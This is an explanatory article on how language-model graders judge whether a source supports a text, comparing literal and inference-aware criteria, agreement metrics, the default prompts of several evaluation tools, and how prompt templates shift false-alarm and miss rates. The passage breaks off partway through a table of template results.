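# Literal and inference-aware criteria when language models grade faithfulness to a source

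## What does an automated faithfulness grader do, and what errors can it make?

An automated faithfulness grader is a language model instructed to decide whether a source supports a text. The source is a document or a set of passages, and the text is usually the output of another language model that was given the source. The grader judges the whole text, each statement in it, or both. Researchers call the property it checks faithfulness, groundedness or factual consistency. All three terms mean that the source supports the text, whether or not the text is true.

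Most graders are used for summarisation or document-based question answering. In summarisation, the original article or report should support every statement in the summary. In document-based question answering, a search system finds passages relevant to a user's question and a model composes an answer from them (this is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). In both tasks, the people who run the system want to know how often the model adds something that the source does not support. Human checkers can find out, but they are expensive. Human checking cost about $4 per biography in *FActScore*, a study of machine-written biographies (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). Older automatic measures count the words that two texts share, so they can score a good paraphrase too low and a summary with one wrong date too high. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in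 Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found that language-model graders were commonly the method that tracked human judgement best.

### The usual pipeline

Most graders work in three steps: they split the text into claims, compare each claim with the source, and combine the verdicts. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a documentation page for an open-source evaluation library, has a small example. The source is one sentence about Albert Einstein, with the birth date 14 March 1879 and the description "German-born". A model answers that Einstein was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The grader splits this answer into two claims, one about the country and one about the date. It accepts the first and rejects the second. The faithfulness score is the share of claims that the source supports:

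faithfulness score = number of supported claims / total number of claims

Here that is 1/2, or 0.5.

Graders split answers into claims because whole sentences are too coarse. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on such a sentence is wrong about part of it. They instead grade "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Splitting also requires deciding what counts as a claim. Greetings and statements such as "I could not find this in the documentation" assert nothing that a source could support. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a software vendor's guide, advises leaving such sentences out, since otherwise a model loses points for admitting that it has no answer.

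To compare a claim with the source, the grader receives both and labels the claim supported or unsupported, sometimes with a separate label for contradiction. It applies the criterion, the rule in its instructions that defines support, at this step. When the source is too long to include in full, a search step first selects the relevant parts. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, gave their grader the five best-matching passages for each claim. If the search misses the right passage, the grader can reject a claim that the full document supports, and changing the criterion won't fix that error.

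The last step can follow a stricter rule than the share of claims. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long answers about documents, fails a whole response if a single claim in it lacks support. Under this rule, a grader that rarely errs on single claims can still fail many fully supported texts. ChatGPT's biographies in *FActScore* averaged about 35 facts. If a grader wrongly rejected 2% of supported claims, each independently of the others, it would fail about half of the fully supported texts of that length (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51). Under the share-of-claims formula, the same errors would lower the score by only two percentage points on average. Error rates for claims and error rates for whole texts are therefore not comparable, even when the grader and the criterion are the same.

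### Faithfulness and truth

A claim can be true but unfaithful to its source. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of a news article about asylum quotas that refers to "Mr Juncker". A model's summary correctly called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", but neither his title nor his first name appears in the article.

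Such additions were common in the summaries they studied. They labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 summaries from BART, an early summarisation model. The source did not support 862 of these. About half of the unsupported entities (441) were true, and the annotators found the other 421 false or could not confirm them. This proportion comes from one older model and one collection of news articles, so it may not hold for current systems.

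A summary can be faithful to its source without being true. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in summaries, gives the hypothetical example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary of that passage would be faithful if it repeated the false claim, and unfaithful if it correctly called water odourless.

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure, which makes published figures hard to compare. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares the two definitions on four kinds of answer. The definitions agree on how to label a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer. They disagree on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference text lacks, which is the Juncker case.

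### False alarms and misses

A grader can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when it rejects a claim or text that humans label as supported, and a miss occurs when it accepts one they label as unsupported.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which includes a second version of the FACTS Grounding benchmark, compares candidate graders with human ratings of 320 responses. Its precision and recall figures for two of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro with the original prompt and GPT-5 with a slightly revised one, work out to these counts:

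| Human label | Gemini 1.5 Pro accepts | Gemini 1.5 Pro rejects | GPT-5 accepts | GPT-5 rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (252) | 249 | 3 (false alarms) | 183 | 69 (false alarms) |
| Unsupported (68) | 58 (misses) | 10 | 22 (misses) | 46 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro raised false alarms on about 1% of the supported responses and missed 85% of the unsupported ones. GPT-5 raised false alarms on 27% and missed 32%. The miss rates are rough because they are based on only 68 responses. A 95% interval around GPT-5's 32% runs from about 22% to 44%.

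Most papers call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives" rather than false alarms and misses, and what those terms mean depends on which class the paper treats as positive. Jacovi and colleagues treat "accurate" as the positive class, so their false positive is a miss, an unfaithful response that the grader accepted. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a study of invented figures in financial text, treats "hallucinated" as the positive class, so its false positive is a false alarm. It reports a false positive rate of 12% for its subtlest category of error, and eight of the nine cases behind that rate involved faithful paraphrases that set off a pattern-matching detector. A reader who applied Jacovi and colleagues' definition would think the detector had accepted invented content in those cases. From here on, every figure appears as a false alarm or a miss, whatever its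 original label.

A second confusion arises because miss rates can have different denominators. Masimov and colleagues report a "miss rate" of 3.2%, meaning the share of accepted claims that were wrong, based on a clinician's blind review of 100 claims their system had accepted. The miss rate in the table above is instead the share of unsupported items that the grader accepted. The two rates can differ greatly. Of the 307 responses that Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted, 19% were unsupported, but these made up 85% of all the unsupported responses in the set.

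The same holds for rejections. GPT-5's false-alarm rate was 27%, but 69 of its 115 rejections, or 60%, were false alarms, because far more responses were supported than unsupported. The cardiology study found a similar pattern for individual claims. An audit of all 606 claims that the grader flagged on the first pass found 284 real errors and 235 mistakes by the grader. The other 87 depended on a different source or a different edition of the guidelines. Counting every flagged claim as an error would have given about twice the real number of errors.

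### Measures of agreement with human labels

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human labels. It can mislead when most texts are faithful: on a set that is 87% faithful, a grader that accepts everything scores 87% but detects no unfaithful texts. Jacovi and colleagues report this 87:13 ratio for the set on which they chose their prompts, although their error rates imply 344 faithful responses and 62 unfaithful ones, which is closer to 85:15. One of their graders, GPT-4o with a prompt template named for SimpleQA (a benchmark of short factual answers), reached 84% accuracy while accepting 61 of the 62 unfaithful responses.

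Three other measures guard against this.

- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of two shares: the supported texts that the grader accepts and the unsupported texts that it rejects. A grader that accepts everything scores 100% on one and 0% on the other, hence 50%, whatever the mix of texts.
- **Macro-F1** computes a score for each class and averages the two. For the supported class the score is 2A / (2A + false alarms + misses), where A is the number of correct acceptances. For the unsupported class, correct rejections take the place of A.
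- **Cohen's kappa** corrects agreement for chance. It equals (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement that two raters would reach if each kept its own overall rate of acceptance but gave its verdicts at random. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Researchers can compute kappa for any two raters without knowing the correct answer, so they also use it to compare two people or two graders. The two graders that Masimov and colleagues compared gave the same verdict 74% of the time, for a kappa of 0.505, which by convention is moderate agreement.

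Applied to the 320 responses, the measures disagree about which grader is better:

| Grader | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 79% | 50% | 44% | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 57% | 57% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 70% | 65% | 0.32 |

GPT-5 is less accurate than a grader that accepts every response without checking it, but it scores well above Gemini 1.5 Pro on the other measures. One of these, kappa, corrects for agreement expected by chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 96% of the responses and humans accepted 79%, so they would agree about 76% of the time by chance, only slightly less than the 81% observed.

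Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that balanced accuracy is the right choice when the purpose of grading is to compare models. Macro-F1 and kappa both shift with the mix of supported and unsupported texts in the test set, so the same grader can look better or worse on a different sample. Their main argument is a short derivation. Let x be the true share of faithful texts from some model, f the grader's false-alarm rate and m its miss rate. The share of texts that the grader accepts is then

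(1 − f)x + m(1 − x)

The measured difference in faithfulness between two models is the true difference multiplied by 1 − f − m. This factor is called Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. Gemini 1.5 Pro has a J of about 0.14 in the table, so with it as the grader, a true gap of ten points between two models would be measured as little more than one point. With GPT-5 as the grader, the measured gap would be four points. The calculation assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on both models' texts, which may not hold if, say, one model paraphrases more freely than the other.

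Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the grader that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 68% for accuracy. They drew the graders' error rates uniformly between zero and one, a much wider spread than real candidates would have, so the ordering is more informative than the size of the gaps. Balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally, but a hospital worried about misses or a publisher dealing with too many false alarms would have reason to weight them differently.

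### What the instructions call support

All these measures assume that it is settled which claims the source supports. Min and colleagues state this assumption for their score, which requires that support be "undebatable". They chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because that combination comes reasonably close to meeting the requirement.

Whether a source supports a claim is often debatable. A second example in the Ragas documentation has the answer "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967". The source passage says the First AFL–NFL World Championship Game took place in Los Angeles on that date, but never uses the words "Super Bowl". The claim scores 1.0 because the rule is that a claim counts if it can be inferred from the passage. A grader could reject it under a literal criterion, which accepts only what the source states in the same words or a close restatement. An inference-aware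 criterion also accepts conclusions that a reasonable reader would draw, so the verdict depends on whether that reader is assumed to know some American football.

*Faithfulness*, a page in the documentation of another evaluation tool, DeepEval, gives the same formula but by default counts a claim as truthful if it contradicts nothing in the retrieved passages. Juncker's title passes under this rule, and so does any invented claim about something the passages don't mention. According to the same page, however, a true claim that is absent from the passages still counts as unfaithful. A score of 0.9 may therefore mean different things in the two tools.

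Human labels also depend on a criterion. If the people who labelled a test set accepted reasonable inferences and the grader's instructions forbid them, every such inference the grader rejects counts as a false alarm, even though the grader followed its instructions. The counts for GPT-5 cannot show how many of its 69 false alarms came from misreading the document and how many came from a stricter standard of support than the human raters used.

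## What can "supported by the source" mean?

The Super Bowl claim and Juncker's title both depend on a fact that the source leaves out. Criteria for support differ over such facts, and over much else. Some reject a plain paraphrase, while others accept claims on subjects that the source never mentions. A short invented source is enough to show the range:

> The Leeds plant closed on 3 March after a fire. Its 240 workers moved to the Bradford site.

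The table applies six criteria to seven claims about these two sentences. The criteria run from strictest on the left to loosest on the right. "Yes" means a grader following the criterion would accept the claim.

| Claim | Verbatim match | Paraphrase | Entailment | Entailment with common knowledge | Probable inference | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Leeds plant closed on 3 March | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
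| The factory shut in early March | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Over 200 people changed workplace | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They moved within Yorkshire | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The fire caused the closure | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty wiring started the fire | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The Leeds plant closed in May | No | No | No | No | No | No |

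### The six criteria

Verbatim match accepts a claim only if its words appear in the source in the same order. A text search can check this without a language model, but the criterion rejects most of what a normal summary contains. It can also accept an unsupported claim. If the source were "The company denied that the Leeds plant closed on 3 March", the first claim in the table would still match word for word.

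Under the paraphrase criterion, "factory" can stand for "plant" and "shut" for "closed". "Early March" is a harder case because it is vaguer than "3 March". The table treats it as a close restatement, on the view that a paraphrase may lose some precision but must not add anything. A grader that required exactly the same content would reject it.

"Over 200 people changed workplace" also loses precision, but it fails as a paraphrase because neither source sentence describes a change of workplace on its own. A reader has to combine them. "Its" refers to the Leeds plant, so the 240 people worked there, and they then moved to a different site. These steps rely only on the meaning of the words and on 240 being more than 200, so the claim must be true if the source is true. This is entailment in the strict sense. The same criterion applies in a long document, though entailment is harder to check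 there because the facts to combine may be pages apart.

"They moved within Yorkshire" depends on a fact from outside the source, that Leeds and Bradford are both in Yorkshire. It also assumes that "Bradford" means the English city and not, say, the one in Pennsylvania. How many such claims pass depends on how much outside knowledge the criterion allows. It might allow what most adults know, what a specialist knows, or anything a web search finds. If web searches are allowed, even the wiring claim could pass, provided an investigator had published a report blaming the wiring. The grader would then be checking whether the claim is true rather than whether the source supports it.

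The source places the fire before the closure and gives no cause. The company might have set the closing date months earlier, so "the fire caused the closure" could be false even if both sentences are true. Most readers would still take the fire to be the reason, so the probable-inference criterion accepts the claim. It rejects the wiring claim because faulty wiring is only one of many causes of factory fires.

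Under the loosest criterion, a claim fails only if the source contradicts it. The closure in May fails, but the wiring passes. The false claim "They moved within Lancashire" also passes, because the source doesn't mention counties. A grader that could use its knowledge of geography would reject that claim. Allowing outside knowledge therefore makes this criterion stricter, although it makes an entailment criterion looser.

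Verbatim match and paraphrase are literal criteria. An inference-aware criterion also accepts entailments and, usually, probable inferences. The order of the middle columns is partly a convention because it depends on two separate choices: which facts the grader may add and how certain the conclusion must be. A criterion that allowed probable inference but forbade outside facts would accept the claim about the cause of the closure and reject the one about Yorkshire, while one that allowed outside facts but required certainty would do the opposite. Telling a grader to be "strict" without specifying what to be strict about leaves both choices open.

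### Formal definitions

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines several of these relations precisely, as the basis for VeriGray, a benchmark of labelled summary sentences. Let D be the source, E outside knowledge, and s the claim. Then ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", ¬s is the denial of s, and E ∪ D is the source and outside knowledge combined.

| Relation | Definition | Leeds example |
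|---|---|---|
| Explicit support | D ⊨ s, and each event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D | The factory shut in early March |
| Implicit support | D ⊨ s, but something in s has no equivalent in D | Over 200 people changed workplace |
| Knowledge-dependent support | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s | They moved within Yorkshire |
| Contradiction | D ⊨ ¬s | The Leeds plant closed in May |
| Fabrication | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s, and E ∪ D ⊭ s | Faulty wiring started the fire |

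(Their own name for knowledge-dependent support is "Out-Dependent".)

In one of their examples of implicit support, an article reports that Eugene won the right to host the 2021 world athletics championships, and that Osaka had also received the 2007 event without a bidding process. A summary adds that this was not the first such award. That statement appears nowhere in the article, but it follows from these two facts. Explicit support can also draw on more than one sentence. "The Leeds plant, whose 240 workers moved to Bradford, closed on 3 March" would count as explicitly supported, since the source describes both events. Support is therefore implicit when the grader must derive something new, regardless of how many sentences it must read.

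Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of language as part of every document rather than part of E, so a grader needs no outside knowledge to read "plant" as "factory". They also assume that D and E do not contradict each other. This assumption matters because in classical logic a contradictory set of statements entails every statement. For example, the *FaithBench* passage in which water has a smell, combined with the outside fact that water is odourless, entails that faulty wiring started the Leeds fire. A source that contradicts itself causes the same problem even without E, and the team removed such documents from its data.

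The definition of knowledge-dependent support has a weakness as a criterion. If E alone entails a claim, then E ∪ D entails it too. "Leeds has a university" is true, so it would count as knowledge-dependent support even though it is unrelated to the plant. The annotators searched the web for outside evidence and cited reliable pages, so a great many true statements could qualify. A narrower definition would add the condition E ⊭ s, so that the source has to contribute something. The Yorkshire claim meets this condition because an atlas does not show that the workers moved.

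Probable inference has no clear place among these definitions, so the claim that the fire caused the closure could receive any of three labels. The source does not strictly entail the claim, and general knowledge about fires does not make it certain, so on a strict reading it is a fabrication, like the wiring claim. But every document comes with knowledge of language, including pragmatics, the study of what people convey by their choice of words. If "closed after a fire" conveys "closed because of a fire", the claim has implicit support. An annotator might also choose the "Ambiguous" label, which is for sentences that would get different labels under different readings.

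The probable-inference criterion needs a different kind of definition. One option is

P(s | D, K) ≥ t

where K is the background knowledge of an assumed reader, P is the probability that this reader would give to the claim after reading the source, and t is the threshold. Suppose a reader gives 95% to the fire as the cause of the closure and 10% to faulty wiring as the cause of the fire. A threshold of 0.9 separates the two claims. At 0.99 the grader rejects both, and at 0.05 it accepts both. A claim that D and K strictly entail has probability 1 and passes at any threshold. The formula makes plain that someone has to choose both K and t. Most instructions to graders contain neither, only a phrase such as "reasonable inference".

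### What a writer implies

The standard account of why readers take the fire to be the cause comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. His essay *Logic and Conversation* (1975) distinguishes what a speaker says from what the speaker implies by saying it, which Grice called an implicature. In his best-known example, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The driver infers that the garage is open, though the passer-by hasn't said so, because the remark would be unhelpful if it were closed, and people in conversation normally try to be helpful and relevant.

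The same reasoning applies to the Leeds plant. A writer who mentions a fire in a sentence about a closure presumably thinks the fire is relevant, most obviously as the cause.

A writer can cancel an implicature but not an entailment. "The Leeds plant closed on 3 March after a fire, although the company had announced the closure in January" is consistent, while "Its 240 workers moved to the Bradford site, but fewer than 200 people changed workplace" contradicts itself. A grader can therefore test a disputed claim by adding its denial to the source. If the result contradicts itself, the source entails the claim. The test cannot separate an implicature from an invention, because a writer can also deny the wiring claim without contradiction. To tell those two apart, a grader has to ask why the writer included the detail.

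This question makes sense only when one writer chose which facts to put together. In document-based question answering, the passages often come from different documents. Suppose one article reports the closure and another reports a fire at the plant, and a search system returns passages from both because they match the query. No writer implied a connection, so a grader that infers a cause from the pairing has much weaker grounds than with the original sentence. An inference-aware criterion written for summaries of a single article may therefore be too lenient for retrieved passages.

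### The textual-entailment debate

Researchers disagreed about what counts as support long before language models did the grading. In 2005 Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised the PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge, a competition in which programs received pairs of short texts and had to decide whether the first entailed the second. Unlike logicians, the organisers counted a text as entailing a statement if a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is most likely true. They assumed that this person had an ordinary understanding of the language and ordinary background knowledge.

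This definition replaces the "must" of strict entailment with "typically" and "most likely", so the claim about the cause of the closure passes. The Yorkshire claim also passes if its geography counts as ordinary knowledge, though British and American readers might disagree about that.

In *Local Textual Inference: Can It Be Defined or Circumscribed?* (2005), Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected that the definition mixed several kinds of inference that linguists can tell apart. They listed entailments, conversational implicatures such as Grice's garage, and conventional implicatures, which attach to particular words or constructions. For example, "its 240 workers" conveys that the plant had 240 workers, although the sentence is about where they went. They also listed inferences from world knowledge, a group with less definite limits. They argued that some of the challenge's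 own examples fitted none of these groups, and proposed adding test items more closely tied to the known patterns.

Christopher Manning defended the informal definition in a reply titled *Local Textual Inference: It's Hard to Circumscribe, But You Know It When You See It – and NLP Needs It* (2006; NLP is natural language processing). Someone who asks a search system why the Leeds plant closed wants the answer "because of a fire", and doesn't care whether it rests on semantics, on implicature or on knowledge of what fires do to factories. A test limited to the inferences that linguists can classify would leave out much of what users need.

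Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied the same year with *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding*. They wanted researchers to mark inferences from world knowledge, not ban them. Both sides accept that useful systems draw such inferences, but they disagree about whether a single yes-or-no label is good enough for a test set.

Manning's argument is a good reason not to give an automated grader a literal criterion when readers would plainly accept the inference. But "you know it when you see it" works as a rule only to the extent that people agree on what they see. Zaenen and colleagues' complaint applies to any grader that returns only "supported", since its user cannot tell whether the verdict is based on the source's words, what they logically imply, or outside knowledge.

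### "According to the source"

Hannah Rashkin and colleagues proposed a different test, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023). An annotator first checks whether the claim is understandable on its own, given the context in which it appears. "They moved within Yorkshire" fails this check if nothing shows who "they" are. The annotator then considers whether a "generic hearer" would agree with the sentence "According to the source, [claim]."

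The words "According to the source" separate faithfulness from truth. They may also make people a little stricter than the 2005 definition would. A reader who would happily infer that the workers stayed in Yorkshire might hesitate over "According to the source, they moved within Yorkshire", because the source doesn't mention Yorkshire. The same reader would probably hesitate less over the cause of the closure. Nothing in AIS rules out either inference, so the hearer decides whether to accept it.

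Ding and colleagues criticise this hearer as an idealisation because real annotators differ in culture and expertise. In their example, a golf article describes the player Jack Nicklaus wearing "a green jacket", and a summary states that he won the Masters Tournament. An annotator who follows golf knows that the winner receives a green jacket, so they read the summary as a paraphrase. An annotator who doesn't know this may find the claim unsupported, and the two can disagree even if both apply AIS correctly.

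The criticism is fair, but it applies to every criterion that depends on what a reader would conclude, including the 2005 definition. Such a criterion has to assume a reader, and in practice the remedy is to describe that reader. Either "a reader who follows professional golf" or "an adult with no knowledge of golf" would settle the green-jacket case, while "a generic hearer" leaves it open.

### Labels for kinds of support

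Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a label for the kind of support. Their provisional list contains direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on added assumptions. Readers rarely have time to check every claim, so they want software to show these labels to help readers check the claims that need it most.

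In one example, a report on a fictional company, Acme, contains the sentence "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". Four commercial systems answered a question about Acme's quarterly revenue. One repeated the figure, another quoted it with some surrounding words, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth paraphrased the sentence and treated "revenue" as "total revenue", which may not be what the user meant. A binary grader would mark all four answers as supported. The question "Is Acme doing well?" is harder, because no sentence in the report can answer it until someone decides what "doing well" means.

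The Leeds claims fit these labels fairly well. "The Leeds plant closed on 3 March" is a quotation, "the factory shut in early March" is a paraphrase, and "over 200 people changed workplace" is a deduction. The Yorkshire claim is a deduction that depends on an assumption. The claim about the cause of the closure is perhaps an induction, and the wiring claim has no support. Readers could use these labels to set their own criteria. A lawyer might trust nothing beyond deduction, while someone skimming the news might accept everything except the wiring claim.

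The boundaries between the labels are also unclear. Suppose the source is "The cat sat on the mat" and the question is whether an animal sat on the mat. Sarkar and colleagues count "yes" as depending on a background assumption, that a cat is an animal. Ding and colleagues count the meanings of words as part of the document, so for them the source alone would entail the answer. The two schemes would also disagree about "over 200 people changed workplace", which relies on workers being people. Sarkar and colleagues warn that almost any inference can seem to need a tacit premise, so the category of added assumptions could grow to include nearly everything.

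Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which they cite as a starting point, might offer one way to limit this. Toulmin, a philosopher, divided an argument into a claim, the grounds for it, and a warrant that links the two. The warrant for the Yorkshire claim is a fact of geography, and the warrant for the closure claim is the expectation that reporters mention causes. If a grader had to write down its warrant, the user could at least see what it had added and decide whether to allow it.

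Sarkar and colleagues describe how researchers could build the taxonomy. They require that trained annotators be able to tell the labels apart and that the distinctions be useful to readers. They have not yet tested either condition, so the case for the labels currently rests on examples like Acme.

### What evaluation tools require

Most people who use a faithfulness score rely on the default prompt of a software package or cloud service rather than writing the criterion themselves. These defaults cover most of the range from requiring that the source entail a claim to requiring only that the source not contradict it.

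Microsoft's default prompt, in *GroundednessEvaluator.cs*, is among the strictest. It is part of an evaluation library for the .NET programming platform and requires that "all content is directly supported by the context". Scores run from 1 to 5. In one worked example, the source reports a 20% rise in profits and the response adds that aggressive marketing caused it. This response gets a 3, the score for accurate content with unsupported additions. A contradiction gets a 2. A response that omits an important detail gets a 4, so "The Leeds plant closed on 3 March" might lose a point for not mentioning the fire, even though the source supports the whole sentence.

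The same evaluator uses a different prompt when it also receives the user's question, and this changes what the scores mean. In that prompt, a wrong date, such as a festival in July that the source places in June, is an example of a 3, and an answer with too little detail is a 4. "The Leeds plant closed in May" would therefore score 2 without a question and 3 in reply to "When did the Leeds plant close?". Averaging scores from tests with and without questions would mix two scales.

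Google offers more than one rule. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that counts a claim as grounded only if it is "wholly entailed by the facts", meaning the passages the user supplies. The service treats each sentence as one claim, so one wrong detail makes the whole sentence ungrounded. "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" fails when the supplied passages about the film *Titanic* name Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio. The prompt in Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* emphasizes instead that the response "does not reference any outside information". That rule excludes Yorkshire, but it is much less clear whether it excludes the cause of the closure, which a grader can infer without any particular outside fact. Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* describes a newer metric that checks for "factuality and consistency" against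 a source text. Consistency could mean entailment or only the absence of contradiction.

Langfuse's sample prompt specifies both of the choices that the word "strict" leaves open. The context must state the claim or directly imply it, and "paraphrase counts, outside knowledge does not, even if the claim is true". According to the guide, graders tend to mark true statements as supported unless the instructions forbid it, and they score good summaries too low unless the instructions allow paraphrase. "Directly imply" clearly covers the claim about the 200 people who changed workplace, but it may or may not cover the claim about the cause of the closure.

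The default instruction in Ragas is similar but shorter. A statement passes if it "can be directly inferred based on the context". This doesn't forbid outside knowledge, and a grader that accepts the Super Bowl claim should presumably accept the Yorkshire one.

Amazon and LayerLens, a company that sells evaluation software, explicitly allow more. With the prompt in AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, a page of instructions for graders that run on that model, the grader checks whether an answer contains information that the passages lack and that "cannot be easily inferred from them via common sense knowledge". AWS does not define common sense. It plausibly includes the idea that a fire can close a factory, but only some people know where Bradford is. AWS's *Amazon Nova Pro* describes a related metric, which compares a response with the user's prompt, as a test of whether information "cannot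 be inferred easily from the prompt". That description does not mention common sense.

LayerLens' *Faithfulness implementation* accepts any reasonable inference that "a domain reader would accept as entailed" and rejects a leap that introduces new facts. A domain reader is a more definite standard than a generic hearer, and it would settle the green-jacket case in favour of the summary. However, an inference can count as grounded and still lower the score, because a perfect 1.0 requires direct support for every claim. An answer with small inferable details that the source doesn't state falls in the band from 0.7 to 0.99.

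The default prompt in TruLens, an open-source evaluation library, contains instructions that can conflict. As printed in Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics*, it tells the grader to give a low score to statements that the source does not directly support. It also tells the grader to "Consider indirect or implicit evidence", so as not to penalise claims for lack of explicit support, and then to make sure that "indirect evidence is not mistaken for direct support". Each instruction is sensible, as the second guards against false alarms and the other two against misses. For the cause of the closure, however, one line could justify a high score and another a low one, so the score probably depends on the model's own habits.

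DeepEval's no-contradiction rule is the loosest of these defaults. *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, by a DeepEval user called eyanpen, describes a system that was asked about a procedure in mobile networks. Its search step retrieved only headings from a table of contents, but the system still wrote a detailed answer. The grader can mark each claim "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know), and it marked all 20 claims "idk". By default, only "no" lowers the score, so the answer scored (20 − 0)/20 = 1.00. With an optional setting that penalises ambiguous claims, the same verdicts would have given 0.00. This is one user's account, but the arithmetic follows from the documented rule.

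The same user found that the grader also marked a general summary sentence "idk" even though the passages contained all the details behind it. The grader seems to have applied a rather literal criterion, while the scoring formula penalized almost nothing. Turning on the penalty would correct the score for invented answers but probably cause false alarms on good summaries.

DeepEval now also has a mode in which a separate model called Jev judges the whole answer. Jev answers three questions: whether the passages support every claim, whether no claim contradicts them, and how much of the answer they support. The score is a weighted average in which the first question counts double. An answer that consists only of "Faulty wiring started the fire" can therefore get three different scores, all called "faithfulness". The default setting gives it 1.0, and the penalty for ambiguous claims reduces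 that to 0. If Jev answered all three questions correctly and with full confidence, its score would be (2 × 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.25.

The next table shows how a grader would judge the three disputed Leeds claims if it followed each tool's wording exactly. The entries are predictions from the text of the rules, which a real model may not follow exactly.

| Tool | Decisive words | They moved within Yorkshire | The fire caused the closure | Faulty wiring started the fire |
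|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "directly supported by the context" | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Google Cloud, grounding service | "wholly entailed by the facts" | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Google Cloud, prompt template | "does not reference any outside information" | Reject | Unclear | Reject |
| Langfuse | "states or directly implies it" | Reject | Unclear | Reject |
| Snowflake (TruLens) | "Consider indirect or implicit evidence" | Unclear | Unclear | Reject |
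| Ragas | "can be directly inferred" | Probably accept | Unclear | Reject |
| AWS | "via common sense knowledge" | Probably accept | Accept | Reject |
| LayerLens | "a domain reader would accept as entailed" | Probably accept | Accept | Reject |
| DeepEval, default | "does not contradict any facts" | Accept | Accept | Accept |

All of them except DeepEval reject the wiring claim, so most of the disagreement concerns inferences and outside knowledge. That disagreement can still change scores a great deal. Consider a three-sentence answer: "The factory shut in early March. Its workers moved within Yorkshire. Faulty wiring started the fire." Under the Langfuse rule, one of the three claims is supported, so the score is 0.33. If Ragas accepts the Yorkshire claim, its score is 0.67. DeepEval gives 1.0 by default. The Google Cloud template gives 0 because it fails a response if any portion is not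 attributable to the source. A team's score could rise or fall by half when it switches tools, even if the system under test stays the same.

Users can also change the criterion, sometimes with only a few words. Ragas' *Modifying prompts in metrics* shows how to replace the instruction in a related metric with one that ends "only mark as supported if directly stated". This criterion is literal, and a grader that followed it would reject even the claim that over 200 people changed workplace. The guide also shows how to supply new examples without changing the instruction. In its sample, the source describes machine learning as a field within artificial intelligence that lets systems learn from data. The example verdicts accept "Machine learning is a subset of AI" and reject "Machine learning uses statistical techniques", which is true but not mentioned in the source. A grader that followed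 this example would probably reject the Yorkshire claim, even though its instruction would still be to accept whatever it can directly infer.

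## How much do the grader's instructions change its error rates?

A grader may not follow its instructions exactly, so to measure the effect of a change in wording, researchers have to give the same grader the same texts under different instructions and compare its verdicts with human labels. The FACTS Grounding team published two such comparisons, in January and December 2025. In both, some changes to the instructions shifted a grader's error rates by tens of percentage points.

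### Seven templates, three graders

Before launching the benchmark, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates on about 400 long responses to requests about a document. Human raters had already labelled each response, and 62 of them contained something the document did not support. The graders were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all from 2024, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the results are still the fullest published record of how the same grader behaves under many sets of instructions.

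Each cell in the table gives misses first and false alarms second, in per cent. The templates are labelled by description, with the paper's own names in brackets.

| Template | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: label each sentence, "be very strict" (JSON) | 34 / 35 | 56 / 5 | 32 / 17 |
| Plain entailment: label each sentence (JSON alt) | 47 / 31 | 69 / 4 | 53 / 12 |
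| Strict, then a second check of each sentence (JSON with double-check) | 26 / 49 | 37 / 21 | 18 / 39 |
| Whole response: one verdict (response-level) | 73 / 7 | 95 / 4 | 94 / 1 |
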